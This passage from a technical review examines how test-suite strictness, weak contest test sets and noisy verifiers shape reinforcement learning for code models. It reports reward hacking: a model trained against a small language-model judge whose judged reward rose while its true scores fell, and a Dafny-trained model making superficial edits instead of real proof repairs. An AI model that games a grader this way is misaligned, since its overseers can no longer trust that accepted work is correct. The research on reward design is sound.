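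Both models started with brute force. The relaxed model tried two small examples and then ran a large test, which hit the tool's 60-second limit. This timeout is odd because the large test had k = 9, and a row of nines is already divisible by 9, so the program as printed should have finished at once. The model wrote that brute force was too slow for large inputs, mentioned time constraints, and submitted the brute-force program anyway. All five of its attempts timed out. Zheng and colleagues explain that the model had already used up its tool budget, but the transcript shows only three of the six calls.

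On the strict model's second call, its large test also timed out. On the third, the model switched to dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem, stores the results and builds the full answer from them.

The first half of a palindrome determines the rest, so there are only $m = \lceil n/2 \rceil$ digits to choose. Number them $x_0, \dots, x_{m-1}$ from the left. Each digit appears twice, except for the middle digit when n is odd. Its contribution to the remainder after division by k is therefore $c_i x_i$, where

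$$c_i = \begin{cases} (10^{\,n-1-i} + 10^{\,i}) \bmod k & \text{if the digit appears twice,} \\ 10^{\,i} \bmod k & \text{if it is the middle digit.} \end{cases}$$

The program first works from the middle outwards. For each position i, it computes the set $S_i$ of remainders that the digits from $x_i$ to the middle can produce together:

$$S_m = \{0\}, \qquad S_i = \{(c_i d + r) \bmod k : 0 \le d \le 9,\; r \in S_{i+1}\},$$

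with d = 0 excluded at the first position. It then chooses the digits from left to right. At each position it takes the largest digit that still leaves the later positions a way to bring the total remainder to 0.

For n = 3 and k = 5, the outer digit has $c_0 = 101 \bmod 5 = 1$ and the middle digit has $c_1 = 10 \bmod 5 = 0$. The middle digit cannot change the remainder, so the outer digit must be a multiple of 5. The program rejects 9, 8, 7 and 6, accepts 5, and then chooses 9 for the middle digit, which gives 595.

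The program tracks at most nine remainders, however long the number is. With 50,000 positions, ten digits and nine remainders, the first pass takes about 4.5 million steps. In the model's own test at n = 100,000, the program took 0.56 seconds for k = 9 and about 0.15 seconds for k = 2 and k = 5. The model used its last two calls to check small examples, then submitted the program, which passed.

The strict model's other four attempts failed, three by timing out and one by giving a wrong answer. Together the two models succeeded only once in ten attempts, which is hardly evidence that the strict model is better at this problem. The Falling Bars result is stronger. If the models were equally good and five of the ten attempts succeeded, the chance that all five were the relaxed model's would be 1 in 252. But the team picked Falling Bars from 123 hard problems for its contrast.

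Zheng and colleagues conclude that when a method fails, each model tends to switch to the kind of method its reward favoured. The relaxed model falls back on slow methods that work, while the strict model looks for fast methods even when it cannot get them right. Falling Bars fits this description well, but the palindrome problem fits it less well because the strict model still submitted programs that were too slow in three of its five attempts.

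### How the reward could produce these habits

The verdict applies to the whole attempt, so if a model gives up on a fast method, writes a simulation and passes, it also becomes more likely to give up the next time.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two rewards treat such decisions differently. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains 6 programs that are correct but slow, 1 that is correct and fast, and 9 that are fast but wrong, failing even on small inputs. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 or 0.

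| Program | Number | Advantage under the relaxed reward | Advantage under the strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but slow | 6 | +0.5625 | −0.0625 |
| Correct and fast | 1 | +0.5625 | +0.9375 |
| Fast but wrong | 9 | −0.4375 | −0.0625 |

Under the relaxed reward, most of the positive advantage comes from the six slow programs. The strict reward gives them the same advantage as the wrong programs, as in the distinct-values example.

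That alone does not explain why strict training should lead to more wrong programs, since it pushes slow and wrong programs down equally. A plausible explanation is that attempts with the same approach resemble each other. Ten of the 16 attempts look for a fast algorithm, and one of them succeeds. Under the strict reward, their average advantage is

$$\frac{0.9375 - 9 \times 0.0625}{10} = +0.0375,$$

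compared with −0.0625 for the slow approach. If the update favours approaches as well as individual programs, the model becomes more likely to look for a fast algorithm, even though nine in ten of those attempts are wrong. Under the relaxed reward, the fast approach averages −0.3375 and the slow one +0.5625, so the model moves the other way.

This could also explain why the solve rate hardly changes. Trying fast algorithms more often leads to a few more successes on problems that only a fast program can pass, but to fewer successes on problems where the slow program would have passed, such as Falling Bars. These gains and losses can roughly cancel out.

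Zheng and colleagues offer the similar but more general explanation that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts probably changes which kinds of solution it reinforces. Their transcripts are consistent with this, but they don't measure how often each model attempts each kind of algorithm. Sorting the saved programs by algorithm at every threshold would test the explanation more directly.

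The example also depends heavily on the one full success. If that program were wrong too, all 16 strict rewards would be 0 and the strict reward would give no training signal. The relaxed reward would still give the six slow programs +0.625 each. If every attempt had a 1-in-16 chance of being correct and fast, about 36% of groups would contain no such program. A strict reward would waste all of those groups, while a relaxed reward would waste almost none.

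### Do the same problems change category?

Overall failure rates could be misleading about individual problems. The strict model may have solved the problems on which the relaxed model had been too slow, and given wrong answers on others that the relaxed model had solved. The totals would then show fewer slow programs and more wrong ones, even though no problem went from one kind of failure to the other.

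To check this, Zheng and colleagues compared outcomes under $R_2$ and $R_\infty$ on each of the 123 hard problems, using the 32B pure-reasoning models at step 7,200. Of the resource-limit failures under $R_2$, 43.7% became correctness failures under $R_\infty$. Much of the change therefore happens within the same problems, and the team concludes that the trade-off is not an artefact of combining results from different problems.

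The 43.7% figure needs a baseline, however. In the seed study, the strict model's programs crashed or gave wrong answers in about 49% of all attempts at hard problems, so 43.7% is not unusually high. A model's attempts at one problem also vary, so even two relaxed models that differ only in their random seed would produce some pairs with one slow program and one wrong one. Comparing two such models would show how much of the 43.7% comes from the reward.

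The team made the same comparison for every pair of thresholds at step 3,600. In each pair, the largest movements were between resource-limit failures and correctness failures, not between failure and success. This matches the nearly constant solve rate. A pattern across all pairs is better evidence than a single percentage, though it still lacks the comparison between seeds.

### Do strict tests make programs cautious or inefficient?

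One might also expect strict tests to produce slower programs, because a model that loses its whole reward over a single failed test might learn to bloat its programs with checks for situations that never occur.

The sweep shows the opposite result for speed. Strict training led to fewer programs that exceeded the limits in all three settings, and in the Falling Bars transcript, a strictly trained model sticks with a fast method for too long.

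The worry about inefficiency is partly justified, because a pass-or-fail reward does not depend on speed once a program is within the time limit. Under a 2-second limit, correct programs that take 0.1 and 1.9 seconds earn the same reward. *RLPF* (2026), which proposes a reward based on measured performance, argues that training on correctness alone does not teach models to prefer the faster of two correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) finds that such training has not made models write fast code reliably, and warns that a badly designed speed reward can encourage programs that are fast but wrong. Strict tests can therefore reduce timeouts without making the accepted programs especially efficient.

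There is much less evidence on caution. Zheng and colleagues do not report how much defensive code their models wrote at each threshold, or how long they reasoned, so the sweep offers only indirect evidence on this part of the expectation. If strict training made models reason for much longer, more of their attempts should run out of tokens and end as format errors. In the seed study, correct programs and format errors together made up a slightly smaller share of the strict model's outputs than of the relaxed model's, so the strict model could have had more format errors only if it solved fewer problems.

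The transcripts do not differ consistently in length either. After its first tool call, the strict model had slightly more tokens left than the relaxed model on Falling Bars (46,198 compared with 45,462) but fewer on the palindrome problem (48,438 compared with 51,467). The relaxed model also used all six of its calls on Falling Bars, so the strict model's two final checks on the palindrome problem are not clear evidence of greater caution.

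Results from a much more demanding kind of verifier also fail to support the idea that strictness lengthens outputs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model's responses became shorter during training. After the verifier rejected a program, the model often made superficial edits instead of repairing the proof. There was no comparison run with a more lenient verifier, so the shorter responses may be unrelated to strictness.

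## What existing test suites fail to catch

Zheng and colleagues removed large tests on purpose, but many suites used for training never had them. Most contest sites keep their hidden tests private, so anyone who collects contest problems for training has to produce new tests, and small ones are much easier to produce.

### Slow programs in an early dataset

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) provides an early measurement of this gap. It describes AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for writing contest programs, and CodeContests, the dataset of problems, human solutions and tests made for it. DeepMind trained AlphaCode on human-written programs and used the tests to evaluate it, but later researchers used the same tests as rewards.

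To check how far they could trust the tests, the team picked 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had solved according to the tests, read one accepted program for each, and judged whether it was wrong or too slow. They did the same for APPS, an older dataset, and for a version of CodeContests without the extra tests they later generated.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Right but too slow | Good |
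|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| CodeContests, raw | 12 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| CodeContests, final | 204 | 4% | 42% | 54% |

The paper gives the share of wrong programs and the share that are wrong or slow, so the slow column is a subtraction. (When He and colleagues cite this result, they describe 46% of the accepted programs as correct but too slow. That figure includes the 4% that are wrong.)

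The extra tests were very good at catching wrong answers but much worse at catching slow programs. A script mutated existing tests by adding to or subtracting from a number, flipping bits, or swapping and changing characters. These changes do not make an input much longer. The original tests were short too, because Codeforces does not show tests in full when they exceed about 400 characters. In the distinct-values problem, 400 characters hold about 40 numbers, so the slow scan needs at most 780 comparisons.

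The 42% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, because the sample had only 50 programs per dataset. The sample is also unusual because the model made up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem, which gave bad programs many chances to pass the tests. On the other hand, the final figures cover only the validation problems, from which the team had removed any with too few tests. The training problems were not filtered this way and have about 96 tests each, so their tests may well be weaker.

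### Tests that break a problem's own rules

Researchers now have better tests for most of these problems. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped about 1,900 unsuitable problems, such as those that can't be understood without an image, and rebuilt the tests for the other 11,690. Zheng and colleagues used this version, which they call CodeContestsPlus, in their strictness sweep.

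Besides adding large inputs, the rebuilding fixed the problem of invalid tests. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests and found that only 67.1% obeyed the rules in the problem statements. A random change to a valid input often produces an invalid one.

In the distinct-values problem, every number must be at least 1, but a mutation might change a 1 to a 0. A correct program might sort the list and count each number that differs from the previous one, with the "previous" number initially set to 0. This works on every valid input, but on the mutated input the program skips the 0 and prints an answer that is one too low. Li, Choi and colleagues kept a mutated test only if 30 known correct programs gave the same output on it. If none of the 30 uses this method, the invalid test stays in the suite and rejects a correct program that does.

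Invalid tests cause false positives less directly, by taking the place of valid ones. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the problem is to order tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. If a mutation makes two tasks depend on each other, no valid ordering exists, and the test cannot check whether a program orders tasks correctly. If a third of the tests in a suite of 100 are invalid in this way, only about 67 are useful.

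Test suites can also reject correct programs when a problem has several right answers. If a problem asks for an ordering of tasks, for example, many orderings may be valid, but CodeContests stores one expected output and has no program to recognise the others. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Codeforces problems allow more than one answer. They had a language model write checkers for these problems. A checker is a program that reads the input and the submission's output and tests whether the output is acceptable.

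CodeContests+ evaluates test suites on 10,166 problems, using up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each, 1.72 million in total. It measures the share of correct programs that each problem's tests accept (recall) and the share of incorrect programs that they reject. In the original CodeContests, the tests for more than 4,000 problems accepted at most 10% of the correct programs. A model trained on such a problem is rarely rewarded, even for correct solutions. CodeContests+, with about 98 tests per problem, has almost twice as many problems that reach 90% on both measures as the original.

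The result for the original CodeContests dataset is hard to reconcile with a later one. If more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of the correct programs, average recall (the share of correct programs accepted) cannot exceed about 65%. But He and colleagues tested CodeContests on human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems and found an average recall of 86%. The samples differ, and the two teams may also have compared outputs differently on problems with several valid answers. CodeContests certainly has many faulty tests, but the share of problems they make unusable is less certain.

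### Programs that write tests

The simplest way to get new tests from a language model is to ask for them directly, but this tends to produce small inputs, since a model cannot reliably write out a list of 200,000 numbers or a graph with a million nodes. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scores models on how well their tests reveal each type of known fault. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0 on wrong answers and 20.9 on exceeded time limits. All 15 models compared did worse on time limits than on wrong answers.

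Newer methods instead ask the model for a program that generates tests. The same few lines of code can print ten numbers for a small test or 200,000 different numbers for a large one. In CodeContests+, a model reads the problem, lists the constraints and the mistakes that contestants might make, and writes a generator along with about 20 commands for producing inputs of different sizes and kinds. A second program, the validator, checks every input against the constraints. If an input fails, the model is given the reason and revises the generator. A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs.

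The validator can be wrong. Wang and colleagues run it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, and if it rejects one, the model has to fix the validator. This check does not help when the model has completely overlooked a constraint, because the sample inputs pass anyway. Some invalid tests therefore remain in CodeContests+, even though every test has passed its validator.

He and colleagues use four kinds of input in HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems with tests from their HardTestGen method:

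- **Direct inputs.** The model writes ten small inputs itself, modelled on the examples in the statement.
- **Random inputs.** The model writes a function that produces random inputs within the allowed ranges, and the team runs it 20 times.
- **Inputs sorted by answer.** If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, purely random inputs might nearly all have the same one. The model writes a separate function for each answer, and these replace the random inputs.
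- **Hacking inputs.** The model describes flawed programs, such as brute force, works out when they would fail or run out of time, and writes functions that produce those cases.

He and colleagues illustrate the need for the last kind with a problem in which a program must add up the distances from every node in a tree to the root. The obvious program walks up from each node separately. In a random tree with 200,000 nodes, a typical node might be about 12 steps from the root, so the walks take roughly 2.4 million steps and the program passes. If the nodes form a single chain, the walks take almost 20 billion steps. The two inputs are equally large, but only the chain exposes the slow program, and a random generator is extremely unlikely to produce a chain.

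To get the expected outputs, HardTests runs up to eight human-written solutions per problem and looks for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The inputs on which they agree become the tests. Generating the tests with GPT-4o cost about 23 cents per problem.

Themis, the method from Ye and colleagues, also focuses on slow positives. Like the other two, it has a model write a validator and a generator. Running every test on every attempt would make training expensive, so the team then selects a smaller set. They ask models of different sizes to write solutions as programmers of different skill levels would. If the best algorithm for a problem takes on the order of n steps, a simulated beginner might write one that takes n². The team keeps tests that catch such programs, along with the longest and shortest inputs. This leaves about 20 tests per problem, a fifth of the original number.

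### How many bad programs still pass

He et al. compared HardTests with CodeContests and TACO, a large collection of contest problems whose tests come partly from a language model. They had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. To get the true verdicts, they ran the programs on AtCoder's published tests or submitted them to Codeforces. The table shows precision, the share of accepted programs that should have been accepted, for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the weakest of the three models. Difficulty levels run from 1, for beginners, to 7.

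| Test suite | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% |
| TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| HardTests, direct inputs only | 88.3% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 8.0% |
| HardTests, with random or sorted inputs added | 95.0% | 53.2% | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| HardTests, all inputs | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |

The suites hardly differ on easy problems. On the hardest ones, about nine in ten programs that CodeContests accepts are bad, as are almost half of those that HardTests accepts.

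The figures for the hardest problems probably depend on only about 20 good programs from the model, since the suites' recall there is a multiple of 5% (90%, 95% or 100%). If so, CodeContests would have accepted all 20 along with about 165 bad programs, while HardTests would have accepted 19 good programs and 15 bad ones. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily change with another sample.

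In the HardTests rows, adding generated random or sorted inputs raises precision by about 40 points at level 4 and above, and adding hacking inputs raises it by another 8. At level 2, the hacking inputs contribute more, adding 42 points compared with 9 from the random or sorted inputs. Hacking inputs include both tricky small cases and slow worst cases, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from catching slow programs.

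Extra tests catch fewer additional errors when the programmer is better. For GPT-4o's programs on problems at difficulty level 4 and above, precision is 57.7% with CodeContests, 63.3% with TACO and 82.4% with HardTests. For human submissions, TACO has slightly higher precision than HardTests on average, 81.5% compared with 79.1%, though it also rejects many more correct programs. The HardTests paper attributes the difference between models and people mainly to slow programs. Exceeding the time limit accounts for 30.0% of the models' failures and 14.9% of the human ones. Tests that seem adequate for judging people can therefore be too lenient for training a model.

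Ye and colleagues report that the best Themis suites catch 95.6% of faulty programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. The suites still catch 94.7% after being reduced to about 20 tests. But the faulty programs come from the same kind of simulated programmers that the team used to select the tests, which probably favours the reduced suite. The team also does not report results for slow programs and wrong programs separately, so the evidence that Themis catches slow positives is indirect.

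### More tests but smaller inputs

Counting tests does not reveal any of these flaws. Ye and colleagues count an average of 63.5 tests per problem in the TACO problems they used, but 39.7% of those problems have five tests or fewer, and 3,322 of about 12,300 have only one. The average is high because other problems have hundreds.

Even a suite with many tests for every problem can be lenient. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has 25 tests per problem, compared with 101 in the original CodeContests, but it has over 80% more problems whose tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of incorrect ones.

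Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of test suite affects what models learn. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning on the original CodeContests and on the 25-test version of CodeContests+. On LiveCodeBench's hard problems, 28.9% of the programs from the model trained on CodeContests exceeded a time or memory limit, compared with 15.8% for the model trained on CodeContests+. The original suite has more tests, but Zheng and colleagues explain that their inputs are rarely large enough for a slow algorithm to become a problem.

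The two datasets also differ in how many of their tests are invalid, but the threshold sweep used only one dataset and shifted failures in the same direction.

### Training on better tests

Three teams trained some models on older tests and others on newer ones, then compared their LiveCodeBench scores. Each row of the table lists the pass rate after training on the older tests, then the rate after training on the newer ones. The rows are not comparable because the teams used different sets of LiveCodeBench problems.

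| Model | Training tests | All problems | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | CodeContests, CodeContests+ | 62.2%, 63.7% | 78.6%, 81.2% | 32.9%, 34.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | TACO, HardTests | 37.0%, 39.4% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TACO, Themis | 17.9%, 18.6% | 9.3%, 10.9% | 2.5%, 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | TACO, Themis | 18.6%, 19.8% | 10.5%, 12.8% | 3.4%, 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | TACO, Themis | 18.7%, 19.3% | 10.3%, 12.4% | 4.9%, 4.1% |
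| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | TACO, Themis | 18.7%, 20.1% | 9.5%, 12.8% | 4.7%, 5.0% |

The newer tests led to a higher overall score in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Each team was testing its own method, and none of the tables shows the variation between seeds. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points for their 32B model and up to 1 point for their 7B model. Any one of the smaller gains could be chance, but gains in all six comparisons, across three teams, suggest a small real benefit.

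Part of the 1.5-point gain from CodeContests+ may come from the selection of problems, if the two runs trained on different ones. For the CodeContests+ run, Wang and colleagues used only problems whose new tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of incorrect ones. They write that both runs used the same problems, but they describe the other training set only as the original CodeContests.

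He et al. trained Qwen3 4B on about 5,000 problems that appear in both TACO and HardTests, and took the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps. Before training, the model's pass@1 was 38.5%. Training with TACO's tests lowered it to 37.0%, while training with HardTests raised it to 39.4%. The difference was larger for pass@10, which rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO and to 64.8% with HardTests. The evaluation had 105 problems, so these pass@10 gains amount to about one problem with TACO and nine with HardTests.

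Another experiment in the same paper suggests how noisy these scores are. The team sampled programs from Qwen3 4B, sorted them with the HardTests suite, and trained copies of the model to imitate different selections. Pass@1 was 36.0% after training on only passing programs and 34.0% after training on only failing ones. A random mixture should have scored between the two but scored 32.8%. If a result can fall more than a point outside its expected range, the 0.9-point rise in pass@1 from reinforcement learning on HardTests is weak evidence by itself. The increase in pass@10 is more convincing.

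Ye and colleagues also trained a model on KodCode, a dataset whose problems, solutions and tests all come from language models. The average reward quickly approached 1, so most groups of attempts produced no update. The trained model scored 16.4% on LiveCodeBench, barely up from 15.9% before training. Removing problems that were too easy or had too few tests raised the score to 17.5%, and new tests from Themis raised it to 19.4%. The team attributes the initial 16.4% to false positives. Easy problems would also have made the reward rise quickly, but the gain from 17.5% to 19.4% came after those problems had been removed.

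### Why the threshold sweep left scores flat

The sweep's strictest tests gave no higher solve rate than tests with only small inputs. This may not contradict the results above, because changing the threshold and replacing a test suite are different interventions.

All six rewards in the sweep use tests from CodeContests+. These tests had passed a validator and came with checkers for problems with more than one correct answer. A higher threshold only adds tests, so it cannot raise recall, but a better suite can raise both recall and precision. For programs generated by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, replacing TACO with HardTests raises average recall from 79.0% to 91.7% and precision from 61.0% to 79.2%.

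Repairing tests that reject every correct program increases recall and gives the model more problems to learn from. Raising the threshold leaves fewer hard problems to learn from, because more groups fail completely.

Better suites also add edge cases, which can be small, such as a list with one element or a graph with no connections. These take the reward away from programs that give wrong answers. In the sweep, small edge cases count under every threshold, and the larger tests mostly take the reward away from slow programs. Penalising slow programs can push the model towards faster algorithms that it often gets wrong. A suite with new edge cases also penalises many of those wrong attempts.

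None of these teams tested how much each change contributes by training separate models on the original CodeContests with only the invalid tests removed, only checkers added, or only large inputs added.

The conflict is also smaller on hard problems, where the 32B models in the sweep showed the trade-off. CodeContests+ raised the 32B model's solve rate on hard problems by only 1.1 points. That is about one extra problem if the set has the same 123 hard problems as the sweep. The Themis results on hard problems range from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 0.8 points.

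The clearest gains are on medium problems, where all five models with separate figures improved by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the sweep, medium problems showed the trade-off at 7B but not at 32B. The four 7B models in the Themis experiment solve only about a tenth of medium problems, yet the Themis tests improved all four models on them. Larger inputs alone would probably not have produced this improvement.

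## Training on rewards that are sometimes wrong

In the comparisons above, better tests raised overall LiveCodeBench scores by at most 2.5 points, although the older suites accept many bad programs. Training therefore seems to tolerate a lot of wrong rewards. Two experiments measured how much. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026) randomly flipped some results from trusted tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) compared models trained on a test suite with natural gaps to models trained on a much larger suite for the same tasks.

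Both experiments used MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of short exercises with about three tests each. The exercises are far easier than contest problems. The results are good evidence about wrong rewards in general, but only indirect evidence about slow programs.

### Flipping test results at random

Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated on 90 others. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the verifier ran three tests on each attempt, so each group of attempts produced 48 test results. The reward for an attempt was based on the fraction of tests it passed, except that an output with no code block received −0.25, a penalty the team never changed.

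They then flipped results from pass to fail and from fail to pass, using the same probability for both. At a flip rate of 10%, they compared four patterns, which differ in how many results flip together. The table shows the average evaluation reward at the end of training, as a percentage. The evaluation always used the correct test results.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
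| Nothing (no errors) | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| A single result | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| All three results of one attempt | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| One test's results for all 16 attempts | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All 48 results of the group | 88.3% | 89.5% |

Before training, the two models scored 48.7% and 60.9%, so even the most harmful pattern left most of the improvement intact. Patterns that flip results for the whole group did less damage than those that affect attempts separately, but most of these rows are based on one or two runs.

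The team studied whole-group flips in more detail, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. The scores below are averages of two evaluations late in training.

| Share of groups flipped | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% |
| 5% | 88.2% |
| 10% | 88.4% |
| 15% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 88.4% |
| 25% | 87.6% |
| 30% | 87.0% |
| 40% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 35.5% |

At reward error rates up to 20%, the measured loss stays below one point, but the uncertainty is larger than that. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it accounts only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of the 90 problems. Plesner and colleagues avoid calling 20% a safe limit.

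In the runs for which the team recorded pass@k, models trained with reward errors could still solve about as many problems, but less reliably. Flipping 40% of groups lowered the best pass@1 from 81.4% to 75.6%, but the best pass@16 was 89.4% with and without the errors.

Part of the improvement in all these runs probably comes from models learning to finish their answers rather than to program better. Early in training, many outputs run out of tokens before they reach any code. The penalty for missing code is applied correctly at every error rate, so a model can learn to finish even when the test results are useless. The team did not measure how much of the gain comes from this.

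The same paper also includes a small check outside programming, on multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3 8B started at 54.0%, and its best score was 60.0% after training without errors, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. This is weak support for the same conclusion, because each setting had only one run and the training algorithm was different.

### Why random errors do limited harm

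Some algebra explains most of this tolerance. Let $r$ be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a good program and 0 for a bad one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the actual verifier gives. Suppose the verifier accepts a bad program with probability $a$ (the false positive rate) and rejects a good one with probability $b$ (the false negative rate). A bad program then earns $a$ on average and a good one earns $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

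$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r.$$

If the true rewards in a group average $\mu$, the rewards with errors average $a + (1-a-b)\mu$ in expectation. The $a$ cancels in the advantage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde A_i] = (1 - a - b)(r_i - \mu).$$

Every advantage keeps its sign on average and shrinks by the same factor. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the same formula and call the factor $J$, after Youden's index. If $a + b$ is less than 1, the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If it equals 1, the rewards give no signal, and if it is greater than 1, the model learns to write bad programs.

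Take $a = b = 0.1$ and a group of 16 attempts, four of them good.

| | Good program | Bad program | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True advantage | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Average reward with errors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average advantage with errors | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |

Both advantages are 0.8 times their true size.

Training works even when most of the accepted programs are bad. If only one of the 16 attempts in a group is good, the verifier accepts 0.9 good programs and 1.5 bad ones on average, so its precision is below 40%. But it wrongly accepts different bad programs each time. Any particular kind of bad program is made more likely by one group and less likely by many others, and over a long training run the decreases outweigh the increases.

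The errors still slow training, because the algebra describes only the average update. In a group with no good program, a perfect verifier produces no update. A verifier that accepts 10% of bad programs ($a = 0.1$) accepts at least one of the 16 about 81% of the time, and the update then pushes the model in an arbitrary direction. On hard problems, where most groups contain no good program, the model needs many more groups before the correct signal stands out.

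Dividing by the standard deviation σ, as standard GRPO does, weakens the signal further. If one attempt in 16 is good, its advantage under a perfect verifier is 3.87. With $a = b = 0.1$ and independent errors, its average advantage is about 2.28, which is 59% of the true value, compared with 80% without the division. False positives increase σ by making the group's rewards more varied.

Whole-group flips avoid both problems. Ignoring the format penalty, flipping every result in a group turns each reward $r_i$ into $1 - r_i$. All the advantages change sign and σ stays the same. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is exactly

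$$(1-p)A_i - pA_i = (1-2p)A_i.$$

If all the attempts in a group have the same reward, they still match after a flip that reverses the whole group, so the error causes no update. Flips that affect attempts separately do create differences in such a group. This is probably why they did more damage in the comparison at 10%, particularly late in training, when many groups consist almost entirely of good programs. The long table above therefore tested an unusually harmless kind of error, since a real verifier does not usually reverse its verdict on all 16 attempts at once.

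### A sweep that cannot compare the two kinds of error

In the formula, false positives and false negatives have the same effect because only $a + b$ matters. In practice, one kind might still do more harm. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with all 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates of 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 50%, one run each. The table gives the best evaluation score for the four combinations in which each rate is either 5% or 50%.

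| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate 5% | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| False negative rate 50% | 89.6% | 78.1% |

Because of how the team introduced the errors, the slightly lower result for false positives (87.8%, against 89.6%) cannot show that they are worse. For each group, the team drew two random decisions. With probability $a$, every failed test in the group counted as passed, and with probability $b$, every passed test counted as failed. If neither happens, the advantages are correct, and if both happen, they all change sign. If only one happens, all the rewards become equal and the group has no effect, apart from the format penalty.

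For $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, the advantages stay correct in 47.5% of groups, vanish in 50% and change sign in 2.5%. Swapping the values of $a$ and $b$ gives the same percentages. The two settings are therefore practically the same experiment, and the 1.8-point difference between them is chance, which gives an indication of how far two single runs can differ.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and draw no conclusion about which kind of error is worse. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless cite the paper as advice to prioritize precision, which its current text does not support.

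Better evidence comes from a study of code generation by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. With the factor $1-a-b$ fixed at 0.3, a model trained with mostly false negatives scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 without errors. False positives probably did more harm because they add more noise to the rewards. Suppose one attempt in 16 is good. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.7$, the verifier misses the good program 70% of the time but never rewards a bad one. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$, it always rewards the good program, but also rewards ten or eleven bad ones on average. The average difference in reward between good and bad programs is 0.3 in both cases.

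### Errors that favour one kind of program

The derivation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any bad program. A verifier with only small tests violates this assumption, because it always accepts programs that give right answers too slowly and always rejects programs that give wrong answers on small inputs.

The earlier group of attempts at the distinct-values problem contains four fast, six slow and six wrong programs. A verifier that accepts all the slow programs and none of the wrong ones has a false positive rate of 6/12 = 0.5 and no false negatives. The next table compares it with a verifier that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes at random. Rewards are 1 or 0.

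| Program | Number | Advantage, perfect verifier | Average advantage, random errors | Advantage, slow programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 4 | +0.75 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Right answers, too slow | 6 | −0.25 | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Wrong answers | 6 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.625 |

The formula still gives the correct average advantage for the 12 bad programs as a whole, which is −0.125 under both verifiers, but it is incorrect for each kind of bad program. The slow programs get the same upward push as the good ones, and the wrong programs get five times the downward push that the formula gives. Further training does not cancel this out, because the verifier makes the same mistake in later groups.

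The false positive rate also changes during training. If training raises the number of slow programs among the 12 bad ones from six to ten, the rate rises from 50% to 83%, even though the tests are the same. A rate measured before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end.

Gupta and Joshi call errors of this kind systematic because they depend on a property of the output other than correctness. Relaxing the coverage threshold introduces systematic errors that depend on the program's speed. As expected, relaxing it in the threshold sweep led to more slow programs and fewer wrong ones.

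Plesner and colleagues also tried a more realistic source of errors. They replaced the tests with a language model judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked at 87.1% and finished at 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B peaked early at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the rewards from the judge kept rising.

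Both judges accepted more than 90% of the good programs, so high recall was not enough to make training work. The smaller judge had lower precision, but this does not prove that low precision made training fail. Each judge graded only programs from the model it was training, and a judge's precision falls when its model writes fewer good programs. Rewards rose while true scores fell, as one would expect if the model had learned to write bad programs that the judge accepted, but the team did not look for specific judging mistakes that the model might have exploited.

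### A test suite with natural gaps

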